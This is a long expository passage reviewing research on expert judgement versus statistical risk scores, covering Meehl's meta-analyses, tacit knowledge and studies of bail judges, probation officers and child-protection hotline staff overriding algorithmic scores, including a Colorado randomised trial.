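Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, collected about 20 studies comparing expert and statistical prediction in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He counted one as favouring the experts, but a critic soon showed that it was a tie. In all the others, the formula was at least as accurate as the experts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, found the same pattern in nearly 100 studies. They also said that a fair test must give both methods the same data and test the formula on new cases rather than those used to set its weights.

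Grove and Meehl summarise a larger search that found 136 studies comparing expert predictions with those of a formula. The experts included doctors, social workers and parole board members, and the outcomes ranged from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. A study counted for one side only if the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50 and 60 per cent of the time. The formula was ahead in 64 studies and the experts in 8, and the other 64 were about even. The 8 studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common. Experience made little or no difference to how well the experts did against the formula.

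*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), put the average advantage of statistical over expert prediction at about 10 per cent. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. Experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the person gives professionals an advantage.

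Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners. They drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies. In the 48 most rigorous comparisons, formulas were 13 per cent more accurate than practitioners, who were clearly more accurate in about a tenth of them.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, summarise this literature as a "Golden Rule": given the same evidence, a statistical rule will forecast social outcomes at least as reliably as a human expert, and usually more so. The counts support this, although experts roughly matched the formula in about half of the studies. A professional who disagrees with a score is therefore relying on a method that often predicts about as well, but nobody has found a field in which experts regularly predict better.

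Experts may compare more favourably with statistical rules in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) finds that such rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgement. It attributes most of the differences to the thresholds that doctors and rules use for treating a patient as possibly ill. A doctor with a lower threshold than the rule will miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms, without being any better at telling the sick from the well. Whether the doctor or the rule is preferable then depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms do.

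### Why formulas are hard to beat

Unlike people, a formula gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts. Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), reports that experienced radiologists contradicted themselves on about one chest X-ray in five when they saw the same picture again. Tiredness, the previous case and the order of the file can all shift a judgement in ways unrelated to what will happen to the patient.

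In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg measured how much inconsistency reduces the accuracy of clinical judgment. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists and trainees judged from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then used regression to build a simple model of each judge's ratings. On average, the models were slightly more accurate than the judges. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the judges' ratings.

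The arithmetic explains how this can happen. Regression splits an expert's judgement J into a part M, which the listed cues account for, and a remainder e, which they don't. If R is the correlation between J and M, and Y is the outcome, then

r(J, Y) = R · r(M, Y) + √(1 − R²) · r(e, Y).

If the remainder is only noise, its correlation with the outcome, r(e, Y), is zero, and the expert is less accurate than the model because R, the correlation between the expert's predictions and the model's, is less than 1. But the remainder also contains anything useful that the expert noticed outside the listed cues, including things the expert can't name. When R is 0.8, the expert is more accurate than the model if r(e, Y) is more than a third of r(M, Y).

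Goldberg's result suggests that the parts of his judges' predictions that models of the judges did not capture were mostly noise. But the judges saw only questionnaire scores and never met the patients, so they could not notice pallor or tone of voice. The result is therefore weak evidence about what people notice in person, though it is strong evidence about how they combine facts.

Hillel Einhorn (1972) separated experts' ability to observe relevant features from their ability to combine them into a judgement. He asked pathologists to rate biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then to judge overall severity. Their overall judgements had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings did predict survival, which suggests that the pathologists observed relevant features but didn't weigh them well.

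The people who build a formula also get better feedback than caseworkers do. The Douglas County team could look up what had happened after each past referral. A caseworker remembers only some of her cases, most likely the disasters, and never hears how most of the others turned out. Even fairly poor weights can predict well, as Burgess's equal weights did, so much of a formula's advantage probably comes from applying the same weights every time.

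### Objections from professionals

Many professionals reply that these studies denied the experts their usual information. Grove and Meehl point out that in most of the 136 studies the experts had everything the formula had and more, and that the formula never had more than the experts. This answers the charge that the comparisons were rigged against the experts, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because extra information in a file is a poor substitute for spending several shifts at a patient's bedside.

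Another objection is that statistics describe groups, whereas the professional must consider one person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a doctor who recommends an operation and, when the patient asks how often it works, replies that every patient is unique. No sensible patient would accept that answer. Someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose the revolver with one bullet over the one with five. Grove and Meehl concede, however, that a person belongs to many groups with different rates, and that the statistics alone don't determine which group to use.

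Some professionals accept that formulas predict better than experts on average but think that they are exceptions. Grove and Meehl argue that if 20 studies each test five experts and only one or two of the 100 beat the formula, nobody can claim to be among those few without a record of their own forecasts. A caseworker who has kept such a record can answer this argument, but few agencies keep one.

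A more serious limitation is that average accuracy doesn't show how often experts are right when they choose which scores to dispute. Grove's team excluded some comparisons in which experts could decline to forecast while the formula had to forecast for everybody. This was fair to the formula, but professionals who can override scores also choose their cases, accepting most scores and disputing a few. An expert could be less accurate than the formula over 1,000 cases and still be right in most of the 20 where she felt strongly enough to object.

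### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the classic example of a justified objection. A formula predicts with 90 per cent confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg and should therefore ignore the formula. A broken-leg case is one in which a decisive fact makes the model's prediction wrong, and the model omits that fact because it occurs too rarely for anyone to have estimated its weight.

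Most of the facts that make professionals doubt a score are far from decisive. For a low-scoring child in Douglas County with a 5 per cent chance of removal from home, the odds of removal are 1 to 19. To make removal more likely than not, a caseworker would need a sign more than 19 times as common among children who are later removed as among children who aren't. A sign three times as common would raise the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. That may well justify a visit, but removal would still be unlikely. If the model already includes the sign, counting it again would overstate the risk.

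Meehl warned that people who are free to override a statistical rule make far too many exceptions. Leli and Filskov (1984) tested something close to this, using a rule that detected progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence-test results. The rule was right in 83 per cent of new cases. Given the same results, experienced clinicians were right in 58 per cent and inexperienced ones in 63 per cent. When they could also see the rule's answer, their accuracy rose to 75 and 68 per cent respectively, but both groups would have done better to accept every answer. However, the clinicians were looking at test results rather than patients, so they had little chance of finding information that would justify an exception.

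### When intuition earns trust

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders whose intuitions had saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that their disagreement was smaller than they had expected. They agree that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agree that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

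Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

Nursing meets both conditions better than most risk work. Patients deteriorate in fairly regular ways, and a ward nurse may find out within hours or days whether a patient she was worried about got worse. Kahneman and Klein include neonatal nurses among their favourable examples. But treatment can make this feedback hard to interpret. If a doctor gives antibiotics because a nurse is worried and the baby stays well, the nurse can't know whether the drugs worked or the baby was never infected.

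Outcomes in child protection are harder to predict because part of a child's future depends on events that nobody can foresee, such as a new partner moving in or a parent losing a job. Feedback is also slower and patchier. The Douglas County tool predicts removal over 24 months, by which time a hotline worker has handled thousands of other calls. If she closes a referral and no one reports the family again, she may never learn whether the child was safe or whether harm went unreported. If the agency removes the child, she can't observe what would have happened at home. Some tasks give quicker feedback. A worker who visits a family every week can soon find out whether she was right that a father would miss his next appointment.

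Parole boards forecast behaviour years ahead but see outcomes only for the people they release, which researchers call the selective labels problem. An overly cautious board member will hear about parolees who reoffend but never learn which prisoners denied parole would not have reoffended. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) use the example of Pennsylvania, where offenders with maximum terms of two years or more are considered for parole at the halfway point. Carroll and colleagues (1982) had compared parole staff's forecasts there with what released offenders later did, and found almost no relation.

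Formulas are also less accurate in irregular environments, but they still tend to predict better than people there. This is because someone building a formula with enough records can find a weak pattern that no individual would notice, and the formula will apply it every time.

An agency can use the two conditions to identify where skilled intuition could develop, but not to establish that a given nurse has it or that a given caseworker lacks it. Calling a field "regular" mainly because its experts have a good reputation also risks circular reasoning.

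### Pairs that a model cannot tell apart

Comparing accuracy can hide real knowledge. Suppose that an outcome depends on two facts, X and U, and that the formula has only X. The expert sees both facts but handles them crudely, noting only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent as well. The formula may then be more accurate, although only the expert knows anything about U. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use this example to argue for a different test. If X is everything the model has, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's forecast, their test tries to reject the hypothesis

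Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that for anyone who already has X, learning the expert's forecast is no help in predicting the outcome. The test goes as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical, or nearly identical, values of X. No model that uses only X can tell identical cases apart.
2. Count the expert's errors on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two forecasts. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
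4. See how often the swapped forecasts do as well as the real ones. If this is very rare, the expert probably knew something that X left out.

A researcher can test a caseworker's intuition on a small scale without a computer. The researcher takes ten pairs of children with identical records, where one child in each pair was later removed from home and the other wasn't, and asks the caseworker which child in each pair was at greater risk. Someone guessing would get at least nine right with probability (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1 in 100. The caseworker doesn't have to explain her choices, so the test works equally well for tacit knowledge.

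Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for such patients, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, and runs from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest patients who score 0 or 1 can go home. The researchers treated admission as a forecast that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients had one of these outcomes.

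| Who was admitted | Share of patients admitted | Decisions that proved correct | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Those scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Those scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Those scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate overall than a simple cut-off. They were plainly trying not to send home anyone in danger, but the most accurate cut-off would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who had a bad outcome.

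The paired test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, 956 were uninformative because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both had had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who did well; in the remaining 2, they had done the reverse. If the doctors had decided by coin toss which patient in each of the 44 pairs to admit, a split this favorable to them would occur less than once in ten billion trials.

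So the doctors knew something that the score left out, but the test doesn't identify it. It could have been a tacit impression of how ill someone looked, or an ordinary fact such as whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine inputs. A fact like that would be private information, which a hospital could add to the score. The test also can't fully separate predicting an outcome from causing it. A patient in a hospital bed is more likely to receive urgent treatment than a similar patient at home, so admission may have caused some of the outcomes that are treated as evidence for the doctors' judgment. The researchers reply that a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides on treatment, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

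Experts' real knowledge may also add little to overall accuracy. In a follow-up study of the same patients, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could no longer usefully rank them by risk. The doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within the groups, but adding those decisions to the forecast lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference within the margin of error.

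Suppose, for example, that doctors admit 50 of 100 patients, of whom 30 have a bad outcome, and send home the other 50, of whom 20 do. The difference between a 60 and a 40 per cent risk would matter a great deal to a patient. But forecasting a 50 per cent risk for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.25, and using the doctors' decisions lowers it only to 0.24.

An agency could still gain by asking for human judgement only where it helps most. Alur and colleagues describe a policy that left the decision to the doctor in one of the seven groups and automated the other 86 per cent. The policy would have admitted 54 per cent of the patients who turned out not to need admission, whereas the doctors admitted 77 per cent. But it would have caught 97.4 per cent of the bad outcomes, below the 99 per cent that guidelines expect.

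### Putting people and models together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that a person working with a model generally did better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The result depended largely on whether the person or the model was stronger. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the model 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the model 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

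A plausible reading is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the model. People who are worse at the task than the model tend to override it in the wrong cases, much as Meehl warned. However, most of these participants were not professionals defending a long-practised skill.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw a model's prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the model didn't have. Seeing the history improved their judgements, but seeing the prediction didn't on average, even though the model was more accurate than most of the radiologists. They gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same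 X-ray.

### Models that use notes and images

Nearly all the formulas in the older studies used a short list of coded facts. Newer models can also use free text and pictures, which once only professionals could interpret. *Health System-Scale Language Models Are All-Purpose Prediction Engines* (Jiang et al., 2023) compared a model trained on hospital notes with six doctors on 20 discharge notes. Of the 11 patients readmitted within 30 days, the model identified 9 and the typical doctor about half, with the same rate of false alarms. Twenty cases are too few to establish much, and the doctors had never met the patients.

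Comparisons from 2025 are larger, but most share that limitation. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published medical cases into puzzles in which the solver asks questions and orders tests. Their system diagnosed about 80 per cent correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent on a sample of the cases. The doctors had to work without colleagues, books or search engines, so the old objection about missing resources fully applies.

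*Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, revised 2025) includes a comparison using real emergency patients. A language model and two senior doctors read the same records and proposed diagnoses. The model did at least as well as the doctors, and its lead was widest at triage, when the records contained the least information. This counts against the idea that people have the advantage when information is scarce, at least when, as here, both the model and the doctors work only from records and cannot see the patient.

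Results for medical images are more mixed. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues tested radiologists and AI models on 50 difficult scans. Qualified radiologists correctly diagnosed 83 per cent, trainees 45 per cent and the best general-purpose model of the time 30 per cent. Models have improved quickly since, so this gap is probably out of date. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah examined whether radiologists could improve the predictions of models designed for chest X-rays. The models were at least as accurate as the radiologists on average, but a radiologist's judgement could still improve the prediction for nearly 30 per cent of patients, whom the researchers could identify in advance.

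These models reduce the professional's private information, but only by the part that gets recorded. A model can use a nurse's note that a baby is "pale and not feeding well", but not a change she noticed and didn't write down. Tacit knowledge consists largely of such unrecorded observations. In the four comparisons with notes or scans, the human judges did not see the person face to face, so the results don't show how much the unrecorded information is worth.

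An agency can use a caseworker's intuition even before she can put it into words. Grove and Meehl see no objection to entering a skilled clinician's rating into a formula as one more predictor, as Wittman did in 1941 with psychiatrists' impressions. A caseworker could rate her worry from 1 to 5 before seeing the risk score, without giving a reason. After enough cases, the agency could work out from the outcomes how much weight to give her ratings.

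## What happened when professionals overrode real scores

Courts, employers and child-protection agencies keep records of cases in which professionals overrode a score, and researchers have tried to compare these overrides with later outcomes. The comparison is difficult because the decision often determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The selective labels problem affects bail judges as well as parole boards. A US judge who sets bail must predict whether the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. Suppose a score recommends releasing 60 of a judge's 100 defendants, and the judge also releases 60, but not the same 60.

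| What the judge did | What the score recommended | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Release | 40 | 6 |
| Released | Jail | 20 | 6 |
| Jailed | Release | 20 | Unknown |
| Jailed | Jail | 20 | Unknown |

Of the 60 people the judge released, 12 missed court. Whether the score would have done better depends on how many of the 20 people jailed against its recommendation would have missed court if released. The judge was right to override the score if that number is above 6 and wrong if it is below 6. Nobody can look it up, because all 20 were in jail on their court dates.

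An analyst could estimate how many of the 20 jailed people would have missed court by using the rate among the 40 people the judge released in line with the score. This assumes that the judge noticed nothing useful beyond the recorded data, which is the point in dispute. Of the 40, 15 per cent missed court. At that rate, 3 of the 20 would have done so, and the judge's overrides look like mistakes. But the judge saw these 20 people. One may have been drunk in the dock, and another may have sworn never to come back. If the judge chose well, perhaps 10 of the 20 would have missed court.

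Overrides can be misjudged even when their outcomes are known. The 20 people whom the judge released against the recommendation missed court 30 per cent of the time, twice the rate of the other people released. But if their predicted risk was 45 per cent, the judge may have picked out the safer people among the high scorers.

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. This lets researchers compare a risk score with judges' decisions without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, of whom 16 miss court, and a strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss court. Researchers know the outcomes for all 80 people the lenient judge released, and can use the score to choose 20 of them to jail. If 9 of those 20 missed court, then 7 of the remaining 60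 did, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 60. This method can only test the effect of jailing more people, and it assumes that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at choosing whom to jail first.

Computer faults and randomized trials can also help. A fault may change the score on the screen without changing anything about the family, and an agency may randomize when staff see a score.

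### Bail judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied hundreds of thousands of New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record, and used the differences between lenient and strict judges to check it. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, following the model either cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime.

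The judges made their decisions before this model existed, so they weren't overriding it. The study shows that their decisions often differed from the scores it later gave, and that the scores were usually the better guide. The study also provides evidence about intuition, because the researchers built a second model of the judges' own decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. Releasing people according to this second model worked better than the judges' actual decisions.

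Unlike the model of their decisions, the judges also responded to whatever else they noticed in court, such as a defendant's manner or whether relatives had come to support him. A judge might well read these signs without being able to explain how. On average, responding to them seems to have made the decisions worse. This counts against tacit knowledge, though the average could hide some judges who read people well. The judges may also have had other aims. The researchers found that their model could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, but a judge who hesitates to jail the mother of a small child is not making a forecasting error.

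Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, which let the researchers estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. About 90 per cent of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 per cent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it.

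The researchers found signs that the successful judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. Economists use "private information" for anything a person knows and an algorithm doesn't, whether or not the person can state it. The study can't show whether the successful judges listened carefully to facts the algorithm lacked or were good at reading people.

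A court could do better by finding out which judges have a good record of overriding scores than by banning overrides or allowing them freely. A ban would lose the contribution of its best judges, and letting everyone override freely would lead to many more bad decisions than good ones. Judges can't easily assess their own records, because their feedback is as one-sided as a parole board's.

### Hiring managers and probation officers

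Hiring has the same problem of missing outcomes, since an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. People hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 15 per cent longer in the job. But workers hired by managers who overrode the ratings more often tended to leave sooner.

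To deal with the missing outcomes, the researchers looked at green applicants whom a manager had passed over but later hired. They stayed longer than the yellow applicants the manager had chosen over them. Where the researchers had figures on output, they also found no sign that exceptions had brought in more productive workers, whom managers might have valued over loyal ones. The managers often had more information than the test provided and may have had strong impressions of the applicants. The study doesn't separate the effect of those impressions from that of favouritism or error, but it shows that the combined effect was harmful.

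Probation services provide more direct records of overrides. Many use an instrument from the Level of Service family, of which the best known is the Level of Service Inventory (LSI). An officer interviews the offender, reads the file and scores several dozen items on matters such as criminal record, work, family and drug use. The total puts the offender in a risk band, which influences how closely the service supervises him. The officer can override the band.

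In Ontario, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that risk bands predicted reoffending less accurately after officers adjusted them. Officers used the override especially often for sex offenders. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, also found that overrides reduced accuracy in Quebec. In the US federal system, which uses a different instrument, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) found that nearly all overrides moved offenders to a higher band. Those offenders reoffended at about the rates expected for their original bands.

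Most of these offenders live in the community, so researchers can see who reoffends. But an upward override brings closer supervision. If that supervision prevents a crime, the override will look mistaken even though it was correct. Closer supervision can also catch more breaches, which may make an unwarranted override look justified.

Officers may also have goals other than predicting reoffending. The LSI predicts new offences in general. An officer who moves a sex offender up a band may agree that he will probably not reoffend, but think that the possibility of a rare and terrible crime justifies extra caution. A service may even require this. Such an override makes the forecast less accurate without showing that the officer misjudged the man.

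These studies are more informative about what officers knew beyond the items on the form. The officers had already met the offender and answered those items, some of which call for judgement, so the score included much of what they had noticed. Their overrides added what the score had not captured, and on average this did not improve the forecast.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In the years after Allegheny County introduced its screening tool in August 2016, a fault corrupted some of the scores. The software sometimes recorded a zero for items in a family's history, such as earlier referrals. Hotline staff didn't know about the fault. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low and a smaller number were too high. Researchers later recalculated the scores with the correct data.

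*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this accident to test whether staff followed the wrong numbers. It excludes referrals that the law required staff to investigate and those about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff did respond to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the children who would have scored high enough for its "mandatory" flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they didn't follow every flag, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged referral. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases, but only 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake because of the fault.

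The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. When a case should have carried the flag, staff were about as likely to investigate it if the displayed score was low as if it was high.

The outcomes of the investigations support these decisions. Among investigated children in the same 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others. This evidence is only partly independent, because the investigators worked for the same agency and could read the same family history.

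The results show that staff can protect families from a faulty tool, but not that they can make better decisions than a working one. "Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which reflects what the tool would have recommended if it had worked properly. The staff's decisions matched the recalculated scores better than the displayed ones.

Staff also need not have suspected an error. If they paid little attention to the score and relied mainly on the call and the family's file, they would still have investigated many families with a troubling history, whatever the screen displayed. From the outside, this would look the same as catching mistakes. The correct records were in the county's database throughout, so a worker could usually have found the missing facts and stated them. The study is therefore good evidence for letting staff check the records, but weak evidence for tacit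 knowledge.

It also mentions a similar accident in Maryland, where people had miscalculated sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but in violent crime cases they more readily accepted ones that were too low. So professionals may catch errors in one direction more than the other, and the direction may depend on what they want to avoid.

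### What experience added

If years of practice give people an unspoken sense of when a score is wrong, senior staff should have caught more of Allegheny's scoring errors than less experienced staff. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this by comparing 11 senior hotline workers with 16 full-time newcomers and 49 temporary or occasional workers. The senior workers had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool was introduced.

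The researchers found that each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points among senior staff and 1.1 among the full-time newcomers, after adjusting for the allegation and other features of a referral. From the lowest score of 1 to the highest of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for newcomers.

But senior staff were no better at compensating for wrong scores. When a referral without the mandatory flag had a displayed score that was too low, senior staff were about 14 percentage points more likely to investigate it than if the same score had been correct. The increase was 15 points for newcomers and 14 for temporary workers. If staff had caught the errors through long experience, the temporary workers should have done worse. The similar results suggest staff relied on something available to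 everyone, such as the call and the file.

Experience may still have been useful. Reading a file that contradicts the screen may take little skill, and senior staff could have been better at assessing an ambiguous call. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior workers. But the researchers had no reliable measure of maltreatment, so they could not establish whether departing from the score led to better decisions.

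All groups corrected low scores more than high ones. The researchers suggest that staff may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. They also suggest that overly high scores may have been harder to spot.

### Overrides and racial gaps

Evidence on race also favours Allegheny's staff. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county investigated every referral scoring 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 71 per cent of referred Black children and 51 per cent of referred white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who saw the scores investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points. Before the county had the tool, the gap was 11.3 points.

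Overrides in both directions narrowed the gap. Staff overrode the score downward for 22.3 per cent of all Black children and 17.6 per cent of white children. By the study's totals, they overrode it upward for about 13 per cent of Black children and just under 20 per cent of white children. The cut-off of 15 is one of the least favourable to the tool, but the staff's gap was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

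A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted later referrals and removals from home, the outcomes it was built to predict, better than the staff did. They also explain that this comparison is unreliable because closing a referral can affect those outcomes. Closing it makes removal less likely, so a correct warning from the tool may be counted as a false alarm. Closing it may also make a new report more likely, which would make the tool look more accurate.

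Staff told the researchers that they corrected for the tool's failure to account for the current allegation and its heavy use of families' records with public services. Some also tried to allow for racial bias in who gets reported. Because staff could state these reasons, the study gives little support to tacit knowledge. Allowing for racial bias is partly about fairness, so the study also shows that overrides can serve a purpose that a measure of accuracy would miss.

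Overrides can also widen racial gaps. In Kentucky, a bail reform recommended release without a cash payment for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* summarises a study by Alex Albright (2019), which found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in counties with more white residents were also more willing to follow the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. Whether overrides help or harm a disadvantaged group seems to depend on who makes them and what the score leaves out.

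### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills measured harm to children without relying on the child-protection agency's own decisions. The February 2026 version of *Better Together?* describes their trial in a large Colorado county, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. A computer randomized whether staff could see each household's risk score, and the household kept the same status if someone reported it again.

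Each weekday morning, teams of about five people discussed the new referrals. They heard the allegation read out, and if the household was in the group with scores, someone usually looked up each child's score. The score was the same kind as Douglas County's and also did not take the new allegation into account. Staff recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. They could disregard it, and the team had to agree on a decision.

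The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the referral. They counted six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, and combined the counts into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
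| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% fewer) | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the fall in injury admissions is suggestive but not conclusive. The result for the worst-affected children is statistically stronger, but the researchers hadn't registered that test in advance. They had chosen the six hospital measures beforehand, but not the index that combined them. The trial detected no change in removals from home or in new referrals, though it was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

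The system was temporarily unavailable for 11 per cent of the children who should have had a visible score. Those children did about as well as the group without scores. This makes the results more credible, because it would be expected if the benefit came from seeing the score.

Staff investigated about 30 per cent of children with or without the tool, and in both groups they were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones. Yet the tool seems to have helped them choose which children to investigate. When staff could see the score, the children they did not investigate had less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited.

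The team's notes may help explain how this happened. With the score available, staff mentioned siblings or custody more often and used more words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits appeared almost entirely in the more complex cases, including those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes. The researchers suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a long history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

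There are also good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. About 30 per cent of children with the top score had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have achieved little. The law requires staff to investigate some allegations and prevents them from investigating others, regardless of the score.

The trial also gives a reason to distrust judgement without a score. When staff couldn't see a score, they investigated Black children with below-average predicted risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar predicted risk. Most of this gap disappeared when staff could see the score. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

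The trial shows what a score can add to staff judgement. Every team was free to override the score, so the trial doesn't directly show how staff using a score compare with the score alone. For that, the county would have needed a third group in which decisions followed the score alone. The law didn't allow this, so the researchers had to estimate the result.

### What the score would have done alone

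For the estimate, the researchers imagined a rule that investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest predicted risk, the same share that staff investigated. They then applied it to the children whose scores staff couldn't see:

1. Where the rule and the staff would have made the same decision, they used the harm that the hospital records showed.
2. Where staff investigated a child but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
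3. Where staff left a child alone but the rule would have investigated, they assumed that an investigation would have reduced the child's harm by a fixed amount, R.

In the third case, if y is the harm the child actually suffered and h is the lowest possible value of the index, the estimated harm is

max(y − R, h).

For example, if a child's harm was 0.5 and R is 0.3, the estimate is 0.2. Nobody knows the true value of R, so the researchers repeated the calculation with a range of values.

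These assumptions favour the rule because they count the benefits of its own investigations but not any harm from cancelling the staff's. Even so, the children did slightly better when staff decided with the help of the score, for any R below 1 standard deviation. That range is generous, since the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who didn't was only about 0.5 standard deviations.

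However, the difference was too small to rule out chance, so the abstract's claim that people with the tool "would outperform algorithmic automation" is too strong with respect to harm. The estimate also assumes that investigation helps every child equally, except where harm is already at its minimum. If investigation helps children with high scores more than others, the rule would do better than estimated for the same average benefit.

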